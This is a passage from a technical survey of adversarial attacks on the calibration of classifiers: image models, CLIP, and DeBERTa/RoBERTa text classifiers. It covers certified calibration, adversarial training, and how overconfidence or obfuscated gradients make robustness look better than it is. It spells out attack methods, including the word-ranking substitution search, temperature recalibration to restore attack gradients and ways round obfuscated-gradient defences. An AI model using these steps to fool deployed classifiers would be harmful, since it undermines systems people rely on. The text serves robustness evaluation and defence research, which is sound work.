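| Mahalanobis | 99.8% | 89.4% | 78.1% |
| SpectralDefense | 100% | 71.6% | 52.3% |

SpectralDefense detects the ordinary attack perfectly but performs close to chance on the overconfidence attack. One likely reason is that an attacker who doesn't need to change the label can stop earlier and disturb the image less. However, SpectralDefense had an AUC of 99.0% for the white-box maximum miscalibration attack on traffic signs. None of these attacks was designed to avoid detection. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) points out that detectors that do well against fixed attacks often fail once the attacker knows about them, so the better scores here are probably optimistic.

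Another possibility is to correct the confidence afterwards. These are the results for the same ResNet-50 under the maximum miscalibration attack:

| Defence | Accuracy | ECE, clean | ECE, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.1% | 0.052 | 0.606 |
| Temperature scaling | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.643 |
| Splines | 87.6% | 0.020 | 0.681 |
| AAA | 88.0% | 0.038 | 0.225 |
| Compression scaling | 88.0% | 0.051 | 0.218 |

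The two ordinary calibration methods, temperature scaling and splines (a smooth curve fitted to the scores), gave the lowest ECE on clean images and the highest under attack. Both learn their correction from clean images. Adversarial training improved calibration under attack somewhat but reduced accuracy.

AAA (Adversarial Attack on Attackers) slightly changes the output scores to send a search like Square Attack in the wrong direction. An attacker who knew about AAA or could compute gradients might bypass it, so its 0.225 reflects this search method more than the model.

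Obadinma and colleagues designed a defence called compression scaling. It divides the confidence scale into 15 equal bins and moves every prediction into the top three or four, so confidence never falls below 80% or 73% respectively. Because accuracy is high, confidence that is always high can't be far off on average, and this alone explains much of the low ECE. In the extreme case, a program could give every ResNet-50 answer a confidence of 88.1%, the model's accuracy. An attack that preserved the labels could not then raise the ECE above about zero, but the confidence would be useless for choosing which cases to check.

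Obadinma and colleagues argue that compression scaling remains useful for this choice because it largely preserves the ranking of predictions by confidence, and wrong answers should still rank near the bottom. This assumes that the attack doesn't give wrong answers very high confidence, but in their own results for the undefended network, wrong answers averaged about 95% confidence and right ones at most 44%. Any method that preserves this ranking also keeps the errors at the top. Reporting AUC or AURC alongside ECE would have shown whether compression scaling corrected anything besides the average confidence level.

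### Certified calibration

Attacks can only show that calibration is at least as bad as what they found. A certificate works from the other side, with a mathematical upper limit on the miscalibration that any perturbation within the budget could cause. Emde, Pinto and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks*, proposed such limits for two metrics. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, summed over the classes and averaged over the inputs:

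$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sum_{k=1}^K\left(p_{ik}-\mathbf 1(y_i=k)\right)^2 .$$

Each input adds its own term, so the worst case for the whole dataset is the sum of the worst cases for single inputs, and Emde and colleagues give a formula for it. The worst case for the ECE is harder to find because it depends on all the inputs together. Changing one confidence can move a prediction into another group, where it may cancel the gap of other predictions or add to it. Emde and colleagues treat this as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables can take only whole values, and obtain approximate limits. They also developed their own calibration attacks and used them in training to improve calibration.

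Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, presented a simpler certificate for medical image classifiers, which needs no retraining. It works on each confidence bin separately. For a bin $k$ and any perturbation $\delta$ with an $\ell_2$ length of at most $R$, they derive

$$\left|A_k(\delta)-P_k(\delta)\right|\ \le\ \left|\hat A_k-\hat P_k\right|+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\alpha)}{2m_k}}+L_kR .$$

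Here $A_k(\delta)$ and $P_k(\delta)$ are the accuracy and average confidence in the bin under attack, and $\hat A_k$ and $\hat P_k$ are the same quantities on clean data. The square-root term allows for the bin having only $m_k$ images, with an error probability $\alpha$ of 5%. The last term limits how far the attack can move the confidence, where $L_k$ is the steepest slope of the confidence among the images in the bin. If a bin has 200 images, a clean gap of 0.05 and a steepest slope of 1, then for $R=0.1$ the limit is about $0.05+0.10+0.10=0.25$.

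The limit covers only images whose confidence is far enough from the edges of the bin that the attack shouldn't move them into another one. The certificate is also weaker than its name suggests, because Fillioux and colleagues estimate the slope at each clean image, and a network can be flat at that point and steep a short distance away. For example, the model that Croce and Hein found with almost no gradient would have an estimated slope close to zero, so the certificate would rule out any change in its confidence under attack, even if the model were steep nearby.

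Another gap is that the square-root term accounts for the effect of random sampling on accuracy, but not for an attacker changing the answers. This omission may be harmless in bins above 50%, because a label that keeps more than half of the probability remains the top prediction. In lower bins, another label can overtake it while the confidence barely changes.

Fillioux and colleagues tested CalCErt with $R=0.1$ on 11 medical datasets and four networks, using random noise and four gradient attacks, including PGD. On eight datasets whose test images resemble the calibration images, the measured miscalibration for the vision transformers stayed below CalCErt's limit in 90% to 99% of the bins. The limits from two simpler methods, which use the miscalibration measured on perturbed calibration images, held in less than half of the bins. A limit of 1 would hold in every bin, so the distance between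 the limit and the measured value matters just as much. For the two smaller transformers, this distance averaged between 0.32 and 0.50. A hospital could be told that the confidence in some bin will be off by at most 0.5 when it is actually off by 0.1.

In the other three datasets, the test images differ from the calibration images, and the limit held in only 23% of the bins for a small ResNet under PGD. The experiments also did not include attacks on calibration itself. The four gradient attacks are standard methods for changing labels, so we don't know how often the limits would hold against the maximum miscalibration attack.

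Fillioux and colleagues stress that CalCErt does not guarantee accuracy. An attack can lower a model's accuracy and confidence together, so that the two still match, as apparently happened to the ensemble of ResNet-50 and ViT. Existing certificates for labels guarantee the answer but not the confidence. Fillioux and colleagues expect it to be difficult to guarantee both, because the two goals interact and may need different kinds of bounds.

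## Image classifiers trained to resist attack

Obadinma and colleagues tested most of their calibration attacks on networks with ordinary training. Networks that have to withstand attacks are often trained adversarially instead, which is meant to keep their predicted labels correct under attack. Adversarial training also tends to make networks less confident, even on clean images, and robust accuracy does not measure this change.

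### Why adversarial training lowers confidence

Ordinary training computes the loss at each training image. Adversarial training computes it at the worst input the attack can find within the budget, so the network has to answer well for a whole neighbourhood of the image. Suppose two networks classify the same photograph of a cat:

| | "Cat" at the photograph | "Cat" at the worst nearby input | Ordinary loss | Adversarial loss |
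|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 99% | 10% | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| Network 2 | 70% | 50% | 0.36 | 0.69 |

Ordinary training would produce a network closer to network 1, and adversarial training one closer to network 2. In network 1, the probability of "cat" falls steeply near the photograph. Adversarial training flattens such slopes but often lowers the peak too.

Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, turn this into a theorem for two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the true probability that an image $x$ belongs to A, and $\alpha$ the probability that the network gives to A. With unlimited data, ordinary training minimises

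$$-z\ln\alpha-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha),$$

which is smallest at $\alpha=z$, so the network would be perfectly calibrated. In adversarial training the attacker lowers the probability of whichever label is correct by some amount $\beta$. The loss becomes

$$-z\ln(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\ln(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \alpha-\tfrac12=(1-2\beta)\left(z-\tfrac12\right).$$

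Every probability moves towards 50%. If 90% of images like $x$ belong to A and $\beta$ is 0.2, the best prediction for A is 74%. Entropy is highest at 50%, so the adversarially trained network's output never has lower entropy than the ordinary network's (Theorem IV.1).

The theorem assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, where repairing one weakness would open another, and that $\beta$ stays constant as $\alpha$ changes. It also requires the labels to be ambiguous. If every image like $x$ belongs to A, the second term of the loss vanishes and the minimum is at $\alpha=1$, with no drop in confidence. Most CIFAR-10 photographs have one clear label, so the theorem probably explains only part of the effect there.

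Another likely cause is that the network still misclassifies many attacked images during training. Cross-entropy penalizes confident errors, so the network learns confidence that suits attacked images. It gives clean images similar confidence because they look almost the same, although it classifies far more of them correctly.

Ledda and colleagues expect adversarial training to protect a network's confidence both from attacks that lower it and from attacks that raise it. With two classes, an attacker who wants maximum entropy has to reach the decision boundary, and adversarial training makes that difficult. For attacks that reduce entropy, they argue that a network that starts with higher entropy is harder to push down to any given level. This second argument is weaker, because entropy that starts higher can also fall further.

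### The same architectures with and without adversarial training

*Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 robust models from the RobustBench collection with ordinary versions of the same architectures. It tested each pair on clean images, under PGD and under Square Attack. The robust models were consistently less overconfident, meaning that their average confidence in wrong answers was lower. The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of adversarial training, because some robust models were also trained on extra data that their ordinary counterparts lacked.

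Comparing each robust model with its ordinary counterpart still helps to separate the effect of training from that of architecture. Two of the robust CIFAR-10 models were much less confident than the rest, but so were their ordinary counterparts. One architecture normalises the network's features and the other averages three networks. These design choices explain the low confidence better than adversarial training does.

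The following AUC values measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones on CIFAR-10:

| Network and training | Clean | PGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, ordinary | 89.6% | 9.4% | 83.5% |
| PreActResNet-18, adversarial | 85.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary | 93.3% | 27.8% | 90.8% |
| WideResNet-28-10, adversarial | 88.5% | 96.4% | 98.2% |

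Under PGD, the ordinary networks are usually more confident when they are wrong than when they are right. Adversarial training reverses this but lowers AUC on clean images by four or five points. One robust PreActResNet-18 avoided nearly all of that drop, with a clean AUC of 89.0%. It used a different method of shrinking its internal feature maps, which Grabinski and colleagues had proposed themselves.

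The effect of adversarial training on calibration is less clear on clean images. Grabinski and colleagues write that robust models are not always better calibrated there, yet they report an average ECE on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for robust models and 0.67 for ordinary ones. The 0.67 can't be an ordinary ECE. Most of the ordinary models are about 95% accurate, so by the upper limit on ECE from the calibration attacks, their average confidence in right answers would have to be at most 35%, but the same paper describes them as highly confident. Its general formula for ECE also covers the largest gap in any confidence group, which might explain the value.

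Adversarial training seems to make calibration on clean CIFAR-10 images worse by the usual definition of expected calibration error (ECE), though it makes models underconfident, which is less dangerous than overconfident. A network with 95% accuracy and 100% confidence in every prediction has an ECE of only 0.05, while the robust CIFAR-10 models that Ledda and colleagues tested are underconfident by 19 points on average.

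Grabinski and colleagues also suspect that robust models mainly resist the kind of attack used in their training, because on the CIFAR datasets the ordinary models had similar or better accuracy under Square Attack. Their ImageNet results don't fit this, because Square Attack reduced the ordinary ResNet-50 to 11.5% accuracy, while the robust models kept between 42% and 61%.

### Attacks on the confidence of 23 robust models

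The paired study used PGD to try to change labels. Ledda and colleagues instead used it to attack confidence directly, in 15 CIFAR-10 models and 8 ImageNet models from the same collection. Their overconfidence attack has the same goal as the one by Obadinma and colleagues, but their underconfidence attack pushes all the probabilities towards equality, not just the top two. Both attacks run for 150 steps, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet.

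ECE doesn't show whether a model is too confident or not confident enough, so they report a signed version without the absolute value, which is roughly accuracy minus average confidence. Positive values mean underconfidence. (Their printed formula subtracts the other way round, but their text and results follow this convention.)

They also measure the "uncertainty span", the average difference between the highest and lowest entropy that the two attacks reach on an image. This table has a selection of the models under their RobustBench names, which consist of an author and a year:

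| Model | Robust accuracy | Signed error, clean | After overconfidence attack | After underconfidence attack | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng2023, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | +0.27 | +0.19 | +0.34 | 0.37 |
| Xu2023, CIFAR-10 | 63.89% | +0.15 | +0.04 | +0.33 | 0.92 |
| Gowal2021, CIFAR-10 | 63.38% | +0.10 | −0.02 | +0.19 | 0.61 |
| Pang2022, CIFAR-10 | 63.35% | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.26 | 0.47 |
| Addepalli2022, CIFAR-10 | 52.48% | +0.39 | +0.29 | +0.44 | 0.34 |
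| Liu2023, ImageNet | 58.48% | +0.16 | +0.02 | +0.24 | 1.35 |
| Wong2020, ImageNet | 26.24% | −0.01 | −0.28 | +0.11 | 2.03 |

On clean images, 21 of the 23 models are underconfident and the other two are off by only one point. Peng2023's average confidence on these images must be about 66%, which is about 27 points below its clean accuracy of 93.27% but only about five points below its robust accuracy of 71.07%. For nine of the 15 CIFAR-10 models, average confidence on clean images lies between robust accuracy and clean accuracy, and for five more it is lower than both. This fits the idea that the models learned confidence levels suited to attacked images, although the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

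The overconfidence attack brought the signed error closer to zero in 18 of the 23 models. As with the ResNet-50 on Caltech-101, an attack that makes a model more confident can make its calibration look better. On CIFAR-10, only five models became overconfident. The attack shouldn't change any labels, so the change in signed error equals the rise in average confidence, which was 4 to 15 points on CIFAR-10. Much of the models' apparent resistance therefore comes from starting out underconfident.

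Wong2020, by contrast, was not underconfident to begin with. Its average confidence rose from about 57% to 84%, at an accuracy of 56%. The bound from the direction-finding results implies that its wrong answers had an average confidence of at least 63%. Evidently, an adversarially trained ImageNet model can still be easy to make overconfident if it does not start out underconfident.

Ledda and colleagues rank the models by span, from narrow to wide. Spans on the two datasets aren't directly comparable, because entropy can reach 2.30 with ten classes and 6.91 with a thousand. A more basic weakness is that a program giving every class the same probability for every image would have a span of zero and rank first. Addepalli2022 ranks second among the CIFAR-10 models, despite having the third-lowest robust accuracy. Its average confidence on clean images is only about 47%, at an accuracy of 86%,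 so its narrow span partly reflects predictions that were already uncertain before the attack. Ledda and colleagues mark the first-place model's result as unreliable because gradient attacks don't work properly on it.

These results are not enough to conclude that existing robust models need no special defence against uncertainty attacks. The tests included no undefended models, so they don't measure how much adversarial training helped. For that comparison, Ledda and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which small perturbations completely broke the uncertainty estimates of undefended models.

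### One number for every model

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy and also lists their clean accuracy, architecture and place of publication, but it has no column for confidence. It measures robust accuracy mostly with AutoAttack, which runs three gradient-based attacks and one black-box attack and counts an image as correct only if the model withstands all of them.

There is a strong case for a single number. When RobustBench set out its aims, more than 3,000 papers had appeared on adversarial robustness, and it was still unclear which methods worked and which had only been tested against weak attacks. If every paper chooses its own attack and budget, a method can look better just because its test was easier. Croce and colleagues set a standard attack and budget, and they also accept results from attacks designed for a particular model. This matters for models such as the one with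 the unreliable span, whose best known robust accuracy comes from adversarial examples made on another model.

The shared measure of robust accuracy also made research on confidence easier. Grabinski and colleagues took their robust models from the RobustBench collection, as did Ledda and colleagues, so the models' robust accuracies could already be compared.

But robust accuracy does not determine signed error or the width of the span. Gowal2021 and Pang2022 differ by only 0.03 points in robust accuracy but by ten points in signed error. Over the 14 CIFAR-10 models with reliable spans, the rank correlation between high robust accuracy and a narrow span is about 0.44, where 1 would mean that both measures rank the models in the same order.

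A larger difference appears when the models see objects they have never learned. Ledda and colleagues showed six of them images from ten new classes and used entropy to tell these from familiar images. Without an attack, Xu2023 was the best of the six, with an AUC of 84.0%. After an overconfidence attack on the new images, its AUC fell to 34.8%, so it was usually more certain about the unknown objects than about the familiar ones. The other five had AUCs between 64% and 68% after the attack. One of them, a larger version of Gowal2021, had a robust accuracy of 66.10%, only two points above that of Xu2023. That small difference in robust accuracy would be a poor guide for choosing a model that has to reject unknown objects.

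A column for clean ECE would be easy to add, but developers could improve it by fitting a temperature without making the model any more robust. It also wouldn't show how confidence changes under attack. If Peng2023's average confidence were 93% on both clean and attacked images, that would match its accuracy on the clean images but exceed its accuracy on the attacked ones by 22 points.

### Accuracy and uncertainty in CLIP models

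*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao et al., 2026) plots robust accuracy together with three measures of confidence. CLIP is a model that turns images and sentences into vectors. It labels an image by finding the label whose sentence, such as "This is a photo of a dog", is closest to the image. This lets it classify images from datasets it was never trained to label, which is called zero-shot classification. To make CLIP more robust, researchers fine-tune its image encoder on attacked images from one dataset and then test it on others.

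Undefended CLIP often becomes more certain under attack. Across 16 datasets and three attacks, Lu and colleagues found that the entropy of its predictions dropped on most datasets while accuracy fell sharply. A system that flagged high-entropy predictions would therefore have issued fewer warnings during the attack than before it.

Their defence, UCAT, tries to preserve information that the softmax throws away. The similarity $s_k$ between an image and label $k$ is a number from −1 to 1, which they convert into an amount of evidence:

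$$\alpha_k=e^{(s_k+1)/0.07},\qquad \alpha_0=\sum_k\alpha_k,\qquad p_k=\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}.$$

With similarities of 0.30 and 0.20 for two labels, the probabilities are about 81% and 19%. Similarities of 0.20 and 0.10 give the same probabilities, but only about a quarter of the evidence. Lu and colleagues distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which is high when several labels fit about equally well, from epistemic uncertainty, which is high when the total evidence $\alpha_0$ is low. The amounts $\alpha_k$ define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, and UCAT minimises

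$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{ce}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_{adv})\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\right).$$

The first term is the cross-entropy on the attacked image. The second keeps the evidence for the attacked image close to the evidence for the clean one.

The plot averages over the 16 datasets, under AutoAttack with a budget of 2/255. One axis is ECE and the other is robust accuracy. The colour and size of each point show two AUC values, for how well each type of uncertainty identifies wrong answers. UCAT has the highest robust accuracy, a lower ECE than the earlier fine-tuning methods and better separation of errors. These are the accuracies in the same setting, together with those under PGD:

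| Fine-tuning method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PMG-AFT | 53.32% | 11.86% | 2.06% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.25% | 20.02% | 12.30% |
| TeCoA | 36.72% | 20.73% | 19.48% |
| UCAT | 45.21% | 22.45% | 20.67% |

TeCoA uses only the first term of UCAT's loss, so the last two rows show that the uncertainty term adds 8.5 points of clean accuracy and 1.2 points under AutoAttack. TGA-ZSR and TeCoA have almost the same accuracy under PGD but differ more under AutoAttack, which is the stronger attack. This is a reduced AutoAttack with only two gradient-based attacks, so the results aren't directly comparable with those on RobustBench. Lu and colleagues report undefended CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 as 0.51% in one table and 5.58% in another.

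One dataset, PCAM, distorts the averages. It has two classes of tissue images, and FARE, another earlier method, scores 50.02% on it without an attack and under every attack, as a model would if it gave every image the same answer. No attack can change such an answer, so it raises the average accuracy under attack. Under AutoAttack, TeCoA scores 49.23% on PCAM and UCAT scores 32.62%. Without PCAM, UCAT's average lead over TeCoA doubles to 2.4 points.

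The two AUC values also depend on temperature, which can change the order of the uncertainties as well as their size. Lu and colleagues compute the two uncertainties at different temperatures, on the grounds that the order stays the same. But consider one image with raw scores of 2, 2 and −8 and another with 3, 0 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their entropies are 0.69 and 0.37. At a temperature of 4, they are 0.83 and 1.03, so the second image becomes the more uncertain one. A different temperature could therefore have changed how well each method appeared to identify its errors.

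The uncertainty term rewards confidence that stays the same under attack rather than confidence that matches accuracy. If the term worked perfectly, UCAT would have the same average confidence on clean and attacked images, although its accuracy is 45.21% on clean images and 20.67% on attacked ones. Its ECE would therefore be at least 0.12 on one of the two. The plot shows ECE only under attack, so a model could do well in it while being badly underconfident on clean images, as many of the robust CIFAR-10 models are.

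## Text classifiers that look robust because they are overconfident

Adversarial training usually makes image classifiers less confident, but it makes some text classifiers report almost 100% confidence in every answer. Under standard attacks, these text classifiers seem to get up to three times as many answers right as ordinary models. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that most of this gain is an illusion. The models are about as easy to fool as before, but the attacks no longer find the sentences that fool them.

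The calibration attacks damaged confidence scores without changing accuracy. With overconfident text classifiers, the measured accuracy under attack is itself wrong, and the confidence scores reveal the problem.

### How an attack on text chooses its words

PGD can change a pixel by a tiny amount, but there is no tiny change to a word. Many attacks on text therefore replace whole words with similar ones and watch the model's probability. A limit on how far the new sentence may differ from the original takes the place of the budget ε. A typical search has four steps:

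1. The attacker asks the model how probable the correct label is for the original sentence.
2. The attacker removes or masks each word in turn and ranks the words by how far that probability falls.
3. Starting with the highest-ranked word, the attacker tries several replacements and keeps the one that lowers the probability most.
4. The attacker moves on to the next word, until the label changes or no words are left.

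Suppose a model correctly labels a film review as negative, and its raw score for "negative" is 4 points above its raw score for "positive". Removing a word shrinks this lead:

| Text | Lead | Probability of "negative" at temperature 1 | At temperature 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole review | 4.0 | 98.2% | 100% |
| Without "dull" | 2.0 | 88.1% | 100% |
| Without "slow" | 3.0 | 95.3% | 100% |
| Without "film" | 3.8 | 97.8% | 100% |

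At a temperature of 1, the attacker starts with "dull". At 0.1, the four probabilities still differ in theory, but only from the ninth decimal place on. Neural networks commonly use 32-bit numbers, and the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so all four probabilities round to exactly 1. The attacker's order for trying the words then becomes arbitrary.

Overconfidence also hinders the third step. Changing the label often takes several replacements, each of which lowers the probability a little. If the probability stays at 1 until the label flips, the attacker can't tell a useful first replacement from a useless one and has no reason to keep it.

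Raina and colleagues compared how an attack ranks words on an ordinary model and on an overconfident copy. The average rank correlation was only 0.29 for the TextFooler attack and 0.28 for PWWS (Probability Weighted Word Saliency). They attribute this to the copy's low sensitivity to changes in the input. Low sensitivity can't fully explain the result for TextFooler, which ranks words by the fall in probability. With two labels, a lower temperature shrinks the differences between words but never reverses them, so the ranking would be identical with unlimited precision, and the mismatch probably comes from rounding.

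### Changing only the temperature

The main experiment uses DeBERTa, a transformer that Raina and colleagues trained to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The dataset, Rotten Tomatoes, has about 1,070 test sentences. They ran four attacks with the default settings of a public library, TextAttack. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, and DeepWordBug changes characters. Then they made two copies of the model that differ from it only in temperature:

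| | Ordinary | Overconfident copy | Underconfident copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence, clean | 97.08% | 99.98% | 50.00007% |
| Accuracy, clean | 88.96% | 88.96% | 88.96% |
| Accuracy, BAE | 31.39% | 37.71% | 31.21% |
| Accuracy, TextFooler | 17.82% | 54.35% | 20.98% |
| Accuracy, PWWS | 20.42% | 59.29% | 25.17% |
| Accuracy, DeepWordBug | 20.11% | 65.60% | 32.18% |

The copies give the same label as the original to every possible sentence, so every sentence that fools the original also fools them. The overconfident copy's robust accuracy therefore can't be above 20.42% for the changes that PWWS may make, even if the accuracy measured with the attack is higher. The 39-point difference corresponds to roughly 400 test sentences for which an adversarial example exists but the search missed it.

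BAE loses much less of its strength than the other attacks. This may be because it takes its replacements from a language model, which produces words that fit the sentence but need not be synonyms. If a single replacement flips the label, the attacker needs little guidance.

Rounding may also explain why the underconfident copy gains less than the overconfident one. The underconfident copy's average confidence is only about a dozen 32-bit steps above 50%. This scale is very coarse, but an attacker can still use it to tell some words apart.

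The illusion also appears with other models and data. The same change in temperature raises accuracy under PWWS from 21.23% to 58.66% for RoBERTa, a similar model. On AGNews, a set of news articles in four categories, it raises DeBERTa's accuracy from 42.25% to 88.21%, close to its clean accuracy of 93.75%. DeBERTa would look almost fully robust to a reader who saw only those last two figures.

### Overconfidence by accident

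This effect is harder to spot when it comes from training than when a developer lowers the temperature on purpose. Raina and colleagues found it while adapting an adversarial training method from image classification to text. The method, DDi-AT, makes several attacked versions of each training example and looks for the update that reduces the worst-case loss fastest. The resulting model had an average confidence of 99.97% and an accuracy of 61.07% under PWWS.

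The cause was a detail of the implementation called gradient normalisation. Training normally changes the parameters $\theta$ in proportion to the gradient of the loss. Gradient normalisation first divides the gradient by its own length, so that in the simplest case

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\beta\,\frac{\nabla_\theta L}{\|\nabla_\theta L\|_2},$$

and every update has the same length $\beta$.

Raina and colleagues don't explain why this raises confidence, but the loss function may explain it. With two labels and a lead of $m$ for the correct one, the cross-entropy is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$ and the size of its slope is $1/(1+e^{m})$. The slope is 0.5 when the scores are tied and about 0.00005 at a lead of 10. Ordinary updates therefore shrink once the model gets its training examples right. Normalised updates don't shrink, so the model can keep widening leads that were already large enough.

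When Raina and colleagues removed the normalisation from DDi-AT, average confidence fell to 96.98%. It was also about 97% with gradient clipping, which shortens a gradient only if it exceeds a threshold. Adding normalisation to ordinary training, with no adversarial examples, raised average confidence from 97.08% to 99.96% and accuracy under the PWWS attack from 20.42% to 53.03%. Adding it to adversarial training based on PGD, which changes the numerical representation of the words, raised accuracy under PWWS from 26.70% to 64.45%. A developer who compared these two PGD results would probably credit the adversarial training, although the difference came from normalisation, which is a change to the optimiser.

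### Recalibrating before the attack

The remedy is to give the search a usable signal. The evaluator first fits a temperature on clean validation data, by minimising the negative log-likelihood:

$$T_a=\arg\min_T\ \sum_i -\log p_{y_i}(x_i;T).$$

The evaluator then divides the model's raw scores by $T_a$, attacks this recalibrated version, and tests the original model on the sentences that the attack found. The last step works because the two versions always predict the same label.

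These are the accuracies under PWWS on Rotten Tomatoes. The last column uses a temperature chosen to make the attack as strong as possible:

| Model | No recalibration | Simple recalibration | Optimised temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.42% | 20.46% | – |
| Overconfident copy | 59.29% | 20.45% | 20.90% |
| Underconfident copy | 25.17% | 27.58% | 20.86% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 53.03% | 21.36% | – |
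| DDi-AT | 61.07% | 23.08% | 22.16% |
| PGD training, normalised gradients | 64.45% | 25.20% | – |

Simple recalibration removes nearly all of the illusion from the overconfident models and leaves the ordinary model's result unchanged. What remains of the gain from PGD training is about five points. (Raina and colleagues also give results for another training method, ASCC, but the recalibrated values match those of its version without normalisation to the last digit under all four attacks. That looks like a copied row, so I'd give it no weight.)

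The illusion can also rank models in the wrong order. DDi-AT creates each training example with a short attack. The model trained with three attack steps per example had 61.07% accuracy under PWWS, compared with 40.06% for the model trained with seven. After recalibration, the accuracies were 23.08% and 31.21%, so a developer who chose the number of steps from the uncorrected results would have picked the less robust model.

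Simple recalibration fails completely for the underconfident copy, whose average confidence was 50.00007% before and 50.00004% afterwards. Raina and colleagues suggest that the fitting method has trouble because the right temperature lies in the narrow range between 0 and 1, while an overconfident model needs some value above 1. The tiny gradient looks like a bigger obstacle, and the attacker's search for words fails for much the same reason. A confidence of 50.00007% corresponds to a lead of about 0.000003 in the raw scores, and at a temperature of 1 the slope of the loss is about half of that. With their settings of 5,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.01, plain gradient descent from 1 would lower the temperature by less than 0.0001, but it would have to fall to about a millionth.

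The optimised temperature avoids this problem because it needs no gradient. Raina and colleagues treat the accuracy under attack as a function of the temperature and look for its minimum:

$$T_a=\arg\min_T\ \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\mathbf 1\left[f(\tilde x_j(T))=y_j\right],$$

where $\tilde x_j(T)$ is the sentence that the attack finds when the raw scores are divided by $T$. The accuracy is high at both extremes and low in between, so a search that keeps narrowing an interval around the lowest point works well. They ran DeepWordBug on validation data at each temperature they tried, and the temperature they found also worked for the other attacks. For the underconfident copy, it lowered accuracy under DeepWordBug from 32.18% to 21.98%, where simple recalibration had reached only 31.52%.

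Trying several temperatures requires a complete attack for each one. If the model is behind a public interface, this takes many similar queries, which the operator might notice and block. Simple recalibration needs only predictions on clean text, and Raina and colleagues recommend it as the minimum for any robustness test.

### Which confidence figure gives the warning

An average confidence of 99.98% at an accuracy of 88.96% should make any tester suspicious, but the usual calibration error would hardly show the problem. The overconfident copy's average confidence is 11.0 points above its accuracy, and the ordinary model's is already 8.1 points above. The ECEs should therefore be close together, at about 0.11 for the copy and between 0.08 and 0.14 for the ordinary model. (Raina and colleagues report 48.82% for the ordinary model, which is impossible under the usual definition with these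 averages.)

Confidence on attacked sentences separates the two much better. Under PWWS, the ordinary model's average confidence falls from 97.08% to 86.04%, while the overconfident copy's falls only from 99.98% to 99.95%. If confidence hardly changes on any input, a search that relies on those changes has little to guide it.

A model saturated in this way can also be well calibrated. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, attacked classifiers that decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The task is easy, and ordinary training pushed the outputs of three convolutional networks to exactly 1 for one label and 0 for the other. The computed gradients were then zero, so standard attacks, including PGD and MIM, failed. Some images kept their correct label even when the attacker could change them without limit. That can't be real robustness, because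 such an attacker could replace a blank bubble with a filled one.

If a model of this kind is right 99.9% of the time and always reports 100% confidence, its ECE is 0.001, which is excellent calibration, but its gradients are useless. Mahmood and colleagues solved the problem with a loss based on the difference between the raw scores, adapted from Croce and Hein's. They calculate that an attack with a success rate of only 5% could change the outcome of some races.

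### Hidden gradients at ordinary confidence

In other systems, even the confidence level does not reveal that apparent robustness is false. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences for image classifiers from a single conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design prevented an attacker from computing a useful gradient. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially.

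One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.62 and 0.68 both become 1111110000. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the encoding unchanged, so the gradient is zero at almost every value. This is true however confident or well calibrated the network is. Dividing the network's raw scores by a temperature wouldn't help the attacker, because the gradient would still be zero.

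Athalye and colleagues ran the network with the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding were a smooth function. When the defence was combined with adversarial training, this attack lowered accuracy from 80% to 30%, which is below the accuracy of adversarial training alone. Other defences change the input at random, so the gradient differs from run to run. Athalye and colleagues attacked these by averaging the gradient over many runs. A third group of defences passes the input through so many computations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. For these, they rewrote the problem in terms of different variables.

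They also listed five warning signs, one of which is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box attack. That sign is less useful for the overconfident text models because a black-box search for words relies on the same saturated probabilities as any other search, whereas black-box attacks on images can often work without gradients.

Adversarial examples from another model reveal the problem but understate it. Sentences that PWWS generated against the ordinary DeBERTa reduced the DDi-AT model's accuracy from 87.90% to 50.00%, while a direct attack reduced it only to 61.07%. After recalibration, the direct attack reduced it to 23.08%, so an evaluation using only the transferred sentences would have missed about two fifths of the loss in accuracy.

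Passing all five tests is weak evidence that a model is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, observed that researchers had started to treat passing the tests as sufficient evidence of robustness, and argued that the list doesn't cover every case. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that it might not.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

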